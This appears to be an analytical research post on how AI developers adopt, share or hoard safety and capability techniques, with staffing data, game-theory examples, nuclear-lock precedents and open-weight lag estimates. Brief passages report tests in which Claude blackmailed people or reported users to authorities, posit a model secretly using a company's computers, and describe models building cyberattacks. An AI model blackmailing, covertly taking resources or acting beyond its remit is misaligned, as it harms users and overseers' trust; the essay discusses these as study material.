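Developers disclose little about their safety staffing. The Future of Life Institute asked them roughly how many full-time technical staff worked on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers. The Chinese start-up Z.ai reported ten or more people, in a centre that works on immediate product safety, such as filters and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

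Job advertisements give a rough idea of priorities. In early March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson found that research of every kind made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31 and 28 percent respectively. These figures don't separate safety research from other research, and they count openings rather than staff. One advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. In about 2025, *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reported fewer safety-relevant openings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind, but it covers only advertised jobs.

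Published research is easier to count. The Future of Life Institute lists technical papers relevant to extreme risks from January 2023 to the end of May 2026:

| Developer | Safety papers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 40 |
| OpenAI | 28 |
| Meta | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 each |

If the number of papers a developer has on the list reflects its absorptive capacity, the sixth prediction implies that the four developers with no papers will be slow to adopt interpretability tools. But Z.ai has safety staff despite having no papers on the list, so a developer that has published no research on extreme risks may still be able to copy a filter.

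The share of research that goes to safety is less certain than the number of safety papers. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling clearly at Anthropic. Yet the Future of Life Institute's count of Anthropic's safety papers rose from 11 in 2024 to 20 in 2025. The share could have fallen while the count rose if Anthropic's other research output grew faster. A reader also pointed out that Finke's sample left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which may explain part of the fall.

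A wider survey, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and several American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 1,178, or about 12 percent, were on safety and reliability. The companies' safety work concentrated on the stages before release. If their staffing follows the same pattern, they have more people ready to adopt a new test than a new way of monitoring models in use.

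Public figures on computing power give little indication of how much developers use for safety work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the computing power that five leading developers use for research and development and for running their models. Those totals include safety work but don't list it separately.

### Where the comparison with armed forces breaks down

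War provides evidence about which innovations work. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites a finding that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets in Ukraine from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, a difference large enough for commanders on both sides to see. The success of a safety filter is harder to observe, because a year without a disaster could mean that the filter worked or that nobody tried to cause one. Failures are much more visible, so the demonstration point for a safety technique, to use Horowitz's term, may be an accident at a developer that lacked it.

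A rival's safety technique also poses no direct danger, unlike HMS *Dreadnought*, which could sink German ships. A better safeguard at one company harms another only if customers or regulators start to expect it.

Steckler argues that armed forces face many barriers to change in peacetime. The US Army, for example, took 12 years to replace its fitness test. Steckler argues that a total war would reduce most of these barriers. AI developers seem to be under something like wartime pressure to copy capability techniques, because they can quickly lose business if they fall behind. The pressure to copy most safety techniques is closer to that of peacetime. Theories based on armed forces at war may therefore lead readers to overestimate how easily safety techniques spread.

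Other differences should make copying easier. AI researchers can leave to work for a competitor, which naval engineers can't normally do. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* describes Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before leaving the industry in September 2026. Moves between rivals carry tacit knowledge, so the long delays that Gilli and Gilli found for jet engines may not apply. These moves probably spread safety techniques less than capability techniques. If safety staff really are only a few percent of the workforce, most of the know-how that moves between companies won't be about safety.

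Equipment is less of an obstacle too. Many developers buy the same kinds of chips, and some mostly rent computing power from other companies. A follower is therefore unlikely to lack the machines it needs, whereas the Soviet Union lacked the machines it needed to make submarine propellers. There are exceptions. OpenAI, for example, was advertising 21 jobs on its own chip project in March 2026, and poorer developers can't afford as much computing power as rich ones. But missing hardware is rarely a good explanation when a large developer fails to copy a filter or a test.

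Finally, armed forces try to keep their best methods secret, while AI developers publish some of theirs. One commenter on Finke's analysis argued that the leading developers rarely share research that improves their best models, but that many still publish commercially useful safety work. If so, secrecy slows the spread of capability techniques more than that of safety techniques, which would partly offset the weaker commercial pressure to copy safety work.

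## Why would a developer adopt a rival's safety technique, or share its own?

A developer that shares a safety technique gives a competitor something for free. Adopting one usually means giving up money, time or model performance, a loss researchers often call the alignment tax. Nuclear powers faced similar choices decades earlier, and theirs is the best-studied case of rivals sharing safety technology.

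### Nuclear locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. It stops anyone without the code, such as a thief or a rogue officer, from arming the weapon. An environmental sensing device protects mainly against accidents, like a warhead falling off a lorry. It blocks detonation until the weapon has gone through the physical conditions of real use, such as the acceleration of a missile launch.

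An unauthorised nuclear explosion in one country could start a war that ruins others, so a state with good locks on its nuclear weapons has a selfish reason to share them with its enemies. The United States has done this for some rivals but not others, and *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) tries to explain why.

Ding's theory starts from how complex the safety technology is. An official can describe a basic lock in a speech or conversation, but a complex one takes tacit knowledge, so engineers from both countries have to work on it together. If the device sits deep inside the weapon, each side also risks revealing how its warheads work or how to defeat their locks. Experts will take that risk only if they trust one another, which takes years of contact. Ding tests the theory on four cases.

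| Rival | Period | Safety technology | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Basic | Shared it |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex | Withheld it |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld it |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared it |

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that the early locks were so simple that American officials could explain them without revealing sensitive weapons information. By the mid-1990s the locks were harder to explain, but American and Russian weapons scientists had begun to visit each other's laboratories. American experts had much weaker ties with their counterparts in China and Pakistan.

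The same country did the sharing in all four cases, so they can't rule out a political explanation. In 1994, Russia was a former enemy on fairly good terms with Washington. Pakistan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave American officials a legal reason for caution. Contact between experts may not be enough either. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing about ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. Experts from the two countries still met there in July 2026.

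Even the inventor of a safety technology can be slow to use the best version of it. In 1981, some two decades after the first permissive action links, mechanical locks still protected about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe, although electronic ones existed and no rival was withholding them. So if an AI developer takes years to adopt a safeguard, that doesn't prove a competitor kept it secret.

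Sharing can also backfire if a safer rival takes more risks. American officials feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). RAND sees a similar danger in AI, because a military is more likely to rely on a model it can control, even if the model is only slightly safer than before. If a safeguard halves the chance of an accident each time a system is used, sharing it increases the expected number of accidents only if use more than doubles. RAND doesn't estimate how large the effect would be for AI.

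### When does adoption pay?

In a simple example, two developers, A and B, each stand to lose 3, perhaps because a serious accident would bring harsh regulation on both. Adopting a safety technique lowers the adopter's payoff by 2, and both avoid the loss of 3 if either adopts it. The table shows how much better off each developer is than if neither had adopted.

| | B adopts | B doesn't adopt |
|---|---|---|
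| **A adopts** | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A gains 1, B gains 3 |
| **A doesn't adopt** | A gains 3, B gains 1 | Both gain 0 |

A does better by adopting if it expects B to do nothing, gaining 1 instead of 0, but does better by free riding if it expects B to adopt, gaining 3 instead of 1. Each would prefer the other to be the one that adopts.

If the two developers choose at the same time and each adopts with a probability of one third, free riding brings an average of 3 × 1/3 = 1. Adopting also brings 1, so neither can do better by changing its plan. The chance that neither adopts is (2/3)², or about 44 percent, even though a single adopter would have left them 4 better off in total.

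If A invented the technique and B can't use it without A's help, A also has to decide whether to release it. If A will use the technique anyway, releasing it for free gains A nothing, because B will free ride on A's use. A benefits from a free release only if it can rely on B to use the technique instead, which would raise A's gain from 1 to 3.

One adopter can protect both developers if, for example, its monitoring catches an attacker who would otherwise have moved on to the other developer's model. Most safety techniques don't work this way. A filter on A's model doesn't stop B's model from helping someone make a weapon. If the shared loss disappears only when both adopt, a lone adopter loses 2, while two adopters gain 1 each. A then benefits from releasing its technique for free, provided that B adopts it.

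In a middle case, each adopter removes half of the loss. One developer's adoption then saves both developers 1.5 each and costs the adopter 2, so neither adopts, although each would be better off by 1 if both did. An enforceable rule requiring adoption would help here, but free release wouldn't, because B wouldn't use the technique even if it had access.

Now suppose the technique also improves the product, and that this is worth 3 to each adopter. Adoption pays whatever the rival does, because the improvement alone more than covers the cost of 2. But A now has a reason to keep the technique to itself. Say that a developer that has it alone also wins customers worth 1 from its rival:

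- If one adopter is enough to protect both, A gains 5 by keeping the technique and 4 by sharing it.
- If both have to adopt, A gains 2 by keeping it and 4 by sharing it.

A developer gains from sharing a technique when a rival's adoption saves the developer more than it loses by giving up its lead. Rivals should therefore most want to copy techniques that improve the product, and owners should be most tempted to keep those same techniques secret.

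The example leaves out the cost of inventing the technique. If research costs another 2, a developer that invents the technique and adopts it alone ends up 1 worse off, although the two developers together would gain 2. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research has this problem because its upfront costs are large and its benefits spill over to others. Developers would then do too little of it, leaving fewer safety techniques to spread.

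### The pressure of a race

The example also leaves out that, in practice, each developer is trying to stay ahead of the other. Gan reviews models of AI races, including a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe. In a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, developers shift towards speed when the industry's resources are split among more of them.

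*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a simple game in which two companies each choose safe or unsafe development in every round. The unsafe choice moves a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and raises its payoff by 1.4, whatever the rival does. Its only drawback is a growing risk to the company itself, which takes effect later. A company that chooses safe development therefore gives up a certain gain now to avoid a possible loss later.

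*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a race of this kind in pairs. The experiment varied how much players stood to lose by taking risks and kept the rules of competition the same. As the title suggests, players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. Volunteers in a game have far less at stake than a company, but if executives react similarly, the developers trying to catch up will be the least willing to give anything up for safety. They are also the ones that would have to copy the leaders' safety techniques.

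Faster progress in safety research might not be enough to stop a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, the maximum. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. When the danger grows in proportion to that gap, racing at full speed can remain a stable outcome even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. The firms can't speed up safety research in this model, so the model doesn't show how they would treat a safety technique they could adopt themselves.

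### Do developers hoard safety research?

The 2025 essay *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that developers may practise "safety hoarding", or holding back important safety research for commercial reasons. It presents its claims about motives as speculation, but states with more confidence that developers keep some safety research private.

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company hadn't published most of its safety work. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that it did publish most of its research on existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Both may be right, because French-Owen mostly saw work on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he met resistance when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risk.

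The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less safe than rivals'. A senior Anthropic employee described a policy of publishing safety research even when this hurt the company commercially, but added that Anthropic didn't publish everything.

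Much of this secrecy probably has an innocent explanation. A busy team may not have time to write a good paper, and a series of small engineering improvements may not seem worth one. The essay accepts that these two reasons probably account for most unpublished safety work. Some findings are also dangerous to publish, such as a working method for getting round a released model's safeguards, and some researchers worry that papers about misbehaving AI will end up in training data and teach future models to misbehave.

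The argument for hoarding also depends on developers gaining something by keeping research private. A company could win business customers as the only supplier of a reliable model. It could also get ahead if governments tightened their rules, because it would comply before its rivals did. But publishing also builds a reputation, and a rival may discover the method while the company waits to release it. The essay's case for waiting is that a breakthrough will attract more attention once the public cares more about safety.

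A commenter on the essay doubted that customers would reward a company for reducing catastrophic risk, because everyone bears that risk and a customer gains almost nothing by choosing the supplier that adds least to it. Customers care much more about everyday failures. The essay's author replied that everyday failures and catastrophic risks overlap. A model that secretly used a company's computers for its own purposes, for example, would be both a business problem and a warning of something worse. If the commenter is broadly right, developers have a stronger motive to keep secret the methods that make a product reliable than the methods that only prevent disasters.

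Developers may also withhold safety research to avoid embarrassment. A company that finds an effective safeguard too expensive to use might keep quiet about it, because critics would ask why it ignored its own invention. Reporting a problem without a solution can also look bad. After Anthropic published tests in which its model Claude blackmailed people or reported users to the authorities, one commenter saw many news articles vilifying Claude. Another thought Anthropic had presented reporting users as a desirable feature, although Anthropic's own document called such behaviour concerning.

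Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the self-driving car industry and found in April 2025 that companies withheld crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge. The data could also reveal how a company had designed its machine-learning system. This precedent applies only partly to AI developers. A self-driving car company must show that its car is safe before selling it, so safety knowledge helps it reach the market. An AI developer can release a model with much less proof of safety, so it has less reason to withhold its own safety research or copy a rival's.

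If developers do hoard safety techniques, rivals will release models that an existing technique could have made safer, and several teams will duplicate each other's work. The essay also describes possible benefits. A public failure that stops short of catastrophe could add to the pressure for stronger rules. Each developer would also have to build its own safety team, which would leave it less capacity for capability work and might help it understand the methods better, as research on absorptive capacity suggests. Rivals do share some things, however. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety problems (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026), though antitrust law can make companies cautious about such arrangements.

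### Could safety research help careless developers win?

Publishing everything might not solve the problem if only some developers used what they read. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an essay from 2026, argues that safety research could then make a catastrophe more likely. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes one.) The argument has four premises:

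1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Careful developers advance more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without a strong push for regulation, careful developers will adopt more of the new safety standards than reckless ones.

If all four are true, each new safety technique slows the careful developers and leaves the reckless ones free to speed up. The reckless developers take the lead, attract more investment and use their better models to improve even faster. According to the essay, this is worse than a world with little safety research, where careful developers would be only slightly slower and could still win through luck or a breakthrough. In the essay's best scenario, governments hold all developers to the same safety standards.

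The claim that more capable developers improve faster is based on their better access to money and the growing use of AI in AI research. But followers can also catch up, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, and distillation makes this cheaper. If a lead kept shrinking, it wouldn't have the runaway effect the argument depends on.

According to the essay, the claim about careful developers being slower is perhaps its weakest. Safety tests use computing power, and a failed test can require weeks of retraining. A careful developer may also turn down profitable work. The essay's example is the dispute in which the US government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stopped federal contractors from using its products.

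Carelessness can also hurt a developer. A serious failure could force it to undo months of work, and businesses may prefer a supplier that doesn't leak their data. The essay replies that a dangerous AI system might hide its faults until it was too late, and that investors who really valued safety would be paying for more safety research. Anthropic is a possible counterexample to the point about investors, since it leads the Future of Life Institute's count of safety papers and has still raised a huge amount of money. Investors may have had other reasons to fund it, but its reputation for caution clearly didn't keep them away.

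The argument depends partly on how much more dangerous reckless developers are than careful ones. Suppose a careful developer has a 60 percent chance of leading and a reckless one has a 40 percent chance. If the chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent when the careful developer leads and 10 percent when the reckless one does, the overall risk is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percent.

A new safety technique then cuts the careful developer's figure from 5 to 4 percent, but slows the developer so much that its chance of leading falls to 50 percent. The risk is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10, which is still 7 percent. With these invented numbers, the technique does harm only if it lowers the careful developer's chance of leading by more than 10 percentage points. It would be surprising for a filter that takes few resources to have that large an effect, but it's easier to imagine for a rule that delays every release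 by months.

The essay's premise of uneven adoption matters most for how safety techniques spread. According to the essay, every developer has a financial motive to skip expensive safeguards, but some leaders' values help their companies resist it. That resistance has limits, as Anthropic showed in 2026 when it dropped its commitment to unilaterally hold back models. The essay also concedes that reckless developers might adopt at least some of the research. If doing so lowered their risk in the essay's example from 10 to 9 percent, the overall risk would fall to 6.5 percent. They would not need regulation to adopt a technique that also improved their product.

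Some developers may lack good safeguards because rivals keep safety techniques secret, or because they don't adopt the techniques that are published, and these problems call for different remedies. If secrecy is the main obstacle, developers that lacked a technique should start using it soon after its owner publishes the details. If they still don't use it, they are more likely unwilling or unable to, and publishing more won't help much.

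### Sharing with a geopolitical rival

A government may object to sharing even when the developers would gain. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in working on AI safety with a rival state. The work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It could expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure. A hostile partner might misuse shared resources or plant a hidden flaw in software that both sides rely on.

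They applied these risks to four areas of research and judged two of them easier to share.

| Area | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as checking how much computing power a training run used | Easier | It mostly confirms claims and doesn't improve a model |
| Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | Easier | They write down what both sides already know |
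| Infrastructure, such as shared software or computing power | Harder | The same resources can serve capability research |
| Evaluations, such as testing a model's skill at cyberattacks | Harder | They can reveal secrets or ways to get more out of a model |

Verification has a precedent in the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, which limited what each side could learn. Inspectors in a data centre might still pick up details of its security, and a partner could build a way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws. Writing protocols carries little technical risk, but states and companies sometimes influence international standards for their own benefit.

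Sharing evaluations is risky because a good test is designed to bring out everything a model can do. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A rival that learned such a trick from a safety test could use it to make its own model more capable. It is less risky to share tests for false or biased answers, or general testing software such as the British government's Inspect.

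Given these judgements, the prediction that published tests will spread first because they're cheap and self-contained may hold only for tests that anyone can download. Tests for the most dangerous abilities may stay within one country. Bucknall and colleagues assessed risks, not benefits, so work in an area they consider harder might still be worth sharing.

RAND adds that interpretability research has occasionally inspired more efficient model designs. These would be especially useful to Chinese developers, because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips. RAND recommends starting with less technical subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, where Americans could also learn from China's experience. It accepts as partly true the objection that Chinese researchers will discover most of the same methods anyway, but thinks even a lead of a few months could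 matter, particularly if AI progress speeds up.

Researchers already share a good deal without formal agreements between their governments. Since 2017 China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most of those papers have no foreign author. Official cooperation is less certain. In late September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Less than a week later, the US president rejected calls for the two countries to work together on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

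## How fast do capability techniques spread?

There are few good records of how long individual capability techniques take to spread between developers. Researchers have instead measured how long the best open-weight models take to match scores that closed models, whose weights are private, reached earlier. Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies that compete with the American developers of closed models, so the gap gives a rough idea of how quickly one group of rivals catches up with another. Most estimates fall between three and eight months.

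### From scores to months

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index, since January 2023. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it put the average gap at four months, or 8 points.

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. The time since that date is the lag for that day, and the published figure, in months, is the average over all the days. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November. Kimi K2.6's score falls between theirs, so on these scores alone it was at least five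 months behind.

The scores are estimates, though. Epoch AI recalculates the index from many random resamples of the test results and counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of them. Under this lenient rule the lag is four months, but it rises to six if the open-weight model must have a higher score outright.

A simpler conversion divides the gap by the leaders' speed:

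$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\text{gap in points}}{\text{points the leaders gain per year}}$$

According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points equals a lag of 12 × 8/14, or about 6.9 months. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for models without reasoning, the same gap equals 16 months. So when scores rise faster, a follower can fall further behind in points while its lag in months stays the same. The headline figure of four months is at the short end of the range that Epoch AI's data support.

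Another measure is the length of task that a model can finish. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. That length is 1.74 times as long for the best closed models as for the best open ones, and it doubles every 5.5 months. The best open models are therefore 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or about 4.4 months, behind.

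The newest figure, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), is shorter. Raschka used an index from the firm Artificial Analysis to find when a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows between such releases, an average over all days, like Epoch AI's, will usually be longer than the lag at release.

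Raschka also found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon is much richer than Moonshot, so money doesn't explain that difference.

### Cyberattacks and other hard tests

Governments run their own tests, partly to learn how long defenders have before anyone can download a model with dangerous skills. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released that June, was closer. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

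*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The models also attacked a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer such networks than short tasks.

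| Measured by | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, 2023–25 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general tests | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general tests | About 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 3 months |
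| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4–7 months |

AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones from January to September 2025, so followers seemed to be catching up on cyberattacks. But the closed models in that comparison came out before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were both big jumps in April 2026. Later tests included those jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest leading models, although by Raschka's general measure it was only 95 days behind at release. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was at the level in October that the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

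Anthropic's researchers were more alarmed by the same model. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own, an ability Anthropic had announced in Mythos Preview five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting Z.ai's model as dangerous, but the five-month gap is close to the figure of six to seven months.

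### Why the gaps may be too short

Developers can train towards well-known tests, which raises scores more than it raises usefulness. A separate analysis in 2026 checked for this by comparing tests with public questions to tests with private ones, using about 110 data points from 17 tests. It measured the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold, such as 50 percent correct, and an open-weight model crossing the same one. The gap was roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

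Tuning to public tests is the obvious explanation, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers probably do more of it. However, the private figure may be somewhat too long. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faults in the hosting can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to part of one supposedly private mathematics test, which could have helped closed models reach a given score earlier. Still, private tests of quite different skills also show a longer gap than public tests do. The gap was about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly from photographs, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

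Unreleased models are a bigger problem, because every measure here starts from the closed model's public release. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis in the open-models newsletter Interconnects, argues that this is the main reason Chinese developers appear to keep up. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and Z.ai can use that time to keep improving its scores. If an American developer finishes a model three months before release and a Chinese rival matches it four months after release, the real lag is seven months.

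Part of that delay is safety testing, so a developer that tests for longer will seem to have a smaller lead, even if rivals are learning no faster.

### Training models to reason before they answer

All these gaps compare results rather than methods. The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 let us examine how a single technique spread. To train one, a developer has a model write out a long series of steps before it answers, then rewards it when a computer can confirm that the final answer is right. Over many rounds, the model learns to check its work and try another approach when one fails.

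OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. When the work began is uncertain, but news reports in November 2023 described an OpenAI project called Q* that was solving mathematics problems, and journalists later linked it to o1. That suggests OpenAI kept the method to itself for at least ten months. Epoch AI lists release dates for an early reasoning model from each of five rivals:

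| Developer | Model | Release | Time since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| xAI | Grok-3 mini | 19 February 2025 | 5.3 months |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 months |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 6.4 months |
| Mistral | Magistral Small | 10 June 2025 | 8.9 months |

These lags are upper limits because some developers released previews earlier. DeepSeek and Alibaba did so in November 2024, and Google did in December. Meta, however, released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 without this kind of reasoning. With Meta included as a sixth follower that hadn't yet adopted the technique, the median lag is about six months, and five of the six had adopted it within nine months.

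So OpenAI kept the method secret for longer before the release than most rivals took to copy it afterwards. One explanation comes from a secondhand account from an unnamed source. According to this account, OpenAI's staff thought that other leading developers had already worked out something similar, when in fact they were well behind. The rivals had put little effort into the method despite rumours and press reports, because they didn't know how important it was or how good the results were. Once o1 was released, they could use it themselves and narrow down the method from its behaviour, even though OpenAI never published it.

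The account fits the dates, but it's also possible that several developers were already working on reasoning models and would have released them in early 2025 anyway. DeepSeek's R1 can't have been the source for all of them. xAI and Anthropic released their models only 30 and 35 days after DeepSeek published R1 and a paper explaining its method, which left little time to read the paper, train a model and test it. They had probably started by the end of 2024 at the latest. It is harder to tell whether they started because of o1.

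Going by the factors from military research, this technique's cost, complexity and reliance on tacit knowledge should have slowed its spread, even though rivals didn't have to reorganise to use it. They still copied it quickly, which suggests that a visible commercial threat can outweigh considerable technical difficulty, at least for developers with strong research teams. The cost also fell quickly. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho cites estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computing power used for o1, though the figure for o1 is largely a guess.

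### A standard for connecting tools

The Model Context Protocol was an easier technique, but it didn't spread any faster. Anthropic published it in November 2024 as a common way to connect a model to outside software and data. A shared standard lets the maker of a calendar program, for example, write one connection that works for every developer's models instead of a separate one for each developer.

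Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced support for the protocol in March 2025, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so in April. The lag was between four and five months for a free, fully documented standard, about the same as for a secret and expensive training method. An announcement is the shallowest form of adoption, so routine use came later.

Anthropic lost little by giving the protocol away. Each new adopter gives software makers more reason to support it, and their work benefits Anthropic's models too. Rivals had less reason to hurry than they had with reasoning, because supporting the protocol added very little to a model until many software makers used it.

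### How the knowledge travels

*Papers* are the most familiar route. Even a partial description can be enough for a determined group. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Leading developers read papers too, so methods that a poorer developer publishes, such as DeepSeek's techniques for saving computing power, can help the companies it is trying to catch.

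GPT-3 is the best-known case in which a published paper wasn't enough for other developers to copy a model quickly. OpenAI described the language model in 2020, but Meta didn't publish its own version, OPT-175B, which it said performed comparably, until 2022. By then EleutherAI, a volunteer group formed to replicate GPT-3, had built a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. GPT-3's weights took up 350 gigabytes, more than four times the memory of the best AI chip available in 2022, so developers had to learn to spread one model across many chips. They also needed enough chips for the roughly 3 × 10²³ calculations that training required. Companies with plenty of expertise and chips built models of that size sooner. Microsoft and Nvidia, for example, announced a much larger one in 2021.

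*Open-weight releases* save a rival much of that work, because it can download the finished model, study its design and train it further. These releases now come often: the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. But weights don't reveal the data used to train them, so a rival still has to guess at part of the method. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

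Staff take tacit knowledge with them when they change employers. Epoch AI notes that researchers have moved from richer companies to poorer ones, such as from OpenAI to Mistral, but also in the other direction. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. This pay gap makes it easier for leading companies to hire staff with a follower's know-how than for followers to hire from the leaders. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions also stay there.

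Reasoning models are the one capability technique with fairly clear dates, but those dates come without a record of who had moved between developers beforehand. The prediction that training recipes spread when people change employers is therefore untested for reasoning models. DeepSeek's speed counts somewhat against the prediction, unless DeepSeek had hired people who had worked on o1.

Some of this know-how may now be spreading through suppliers instead of staff. Interconnects reports, partly from industry rumour, that American data companies now sell Chinese developers the practice tasks used to train reasoning models. Two rivals could then buy the same tasks, and the one that tests less before release would show the results first. The size of this market is very uncertain.

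*Distillation* passes on a model's skills, though not necessarily its safeguards. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on answers from its R1 model. On a test taken from a hard American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, the distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. On easier mathematics, the smallest model scored 83.9 percent, against 97.3 for R1, so a developer that tests only an easy skill may think it has copied more than it has.

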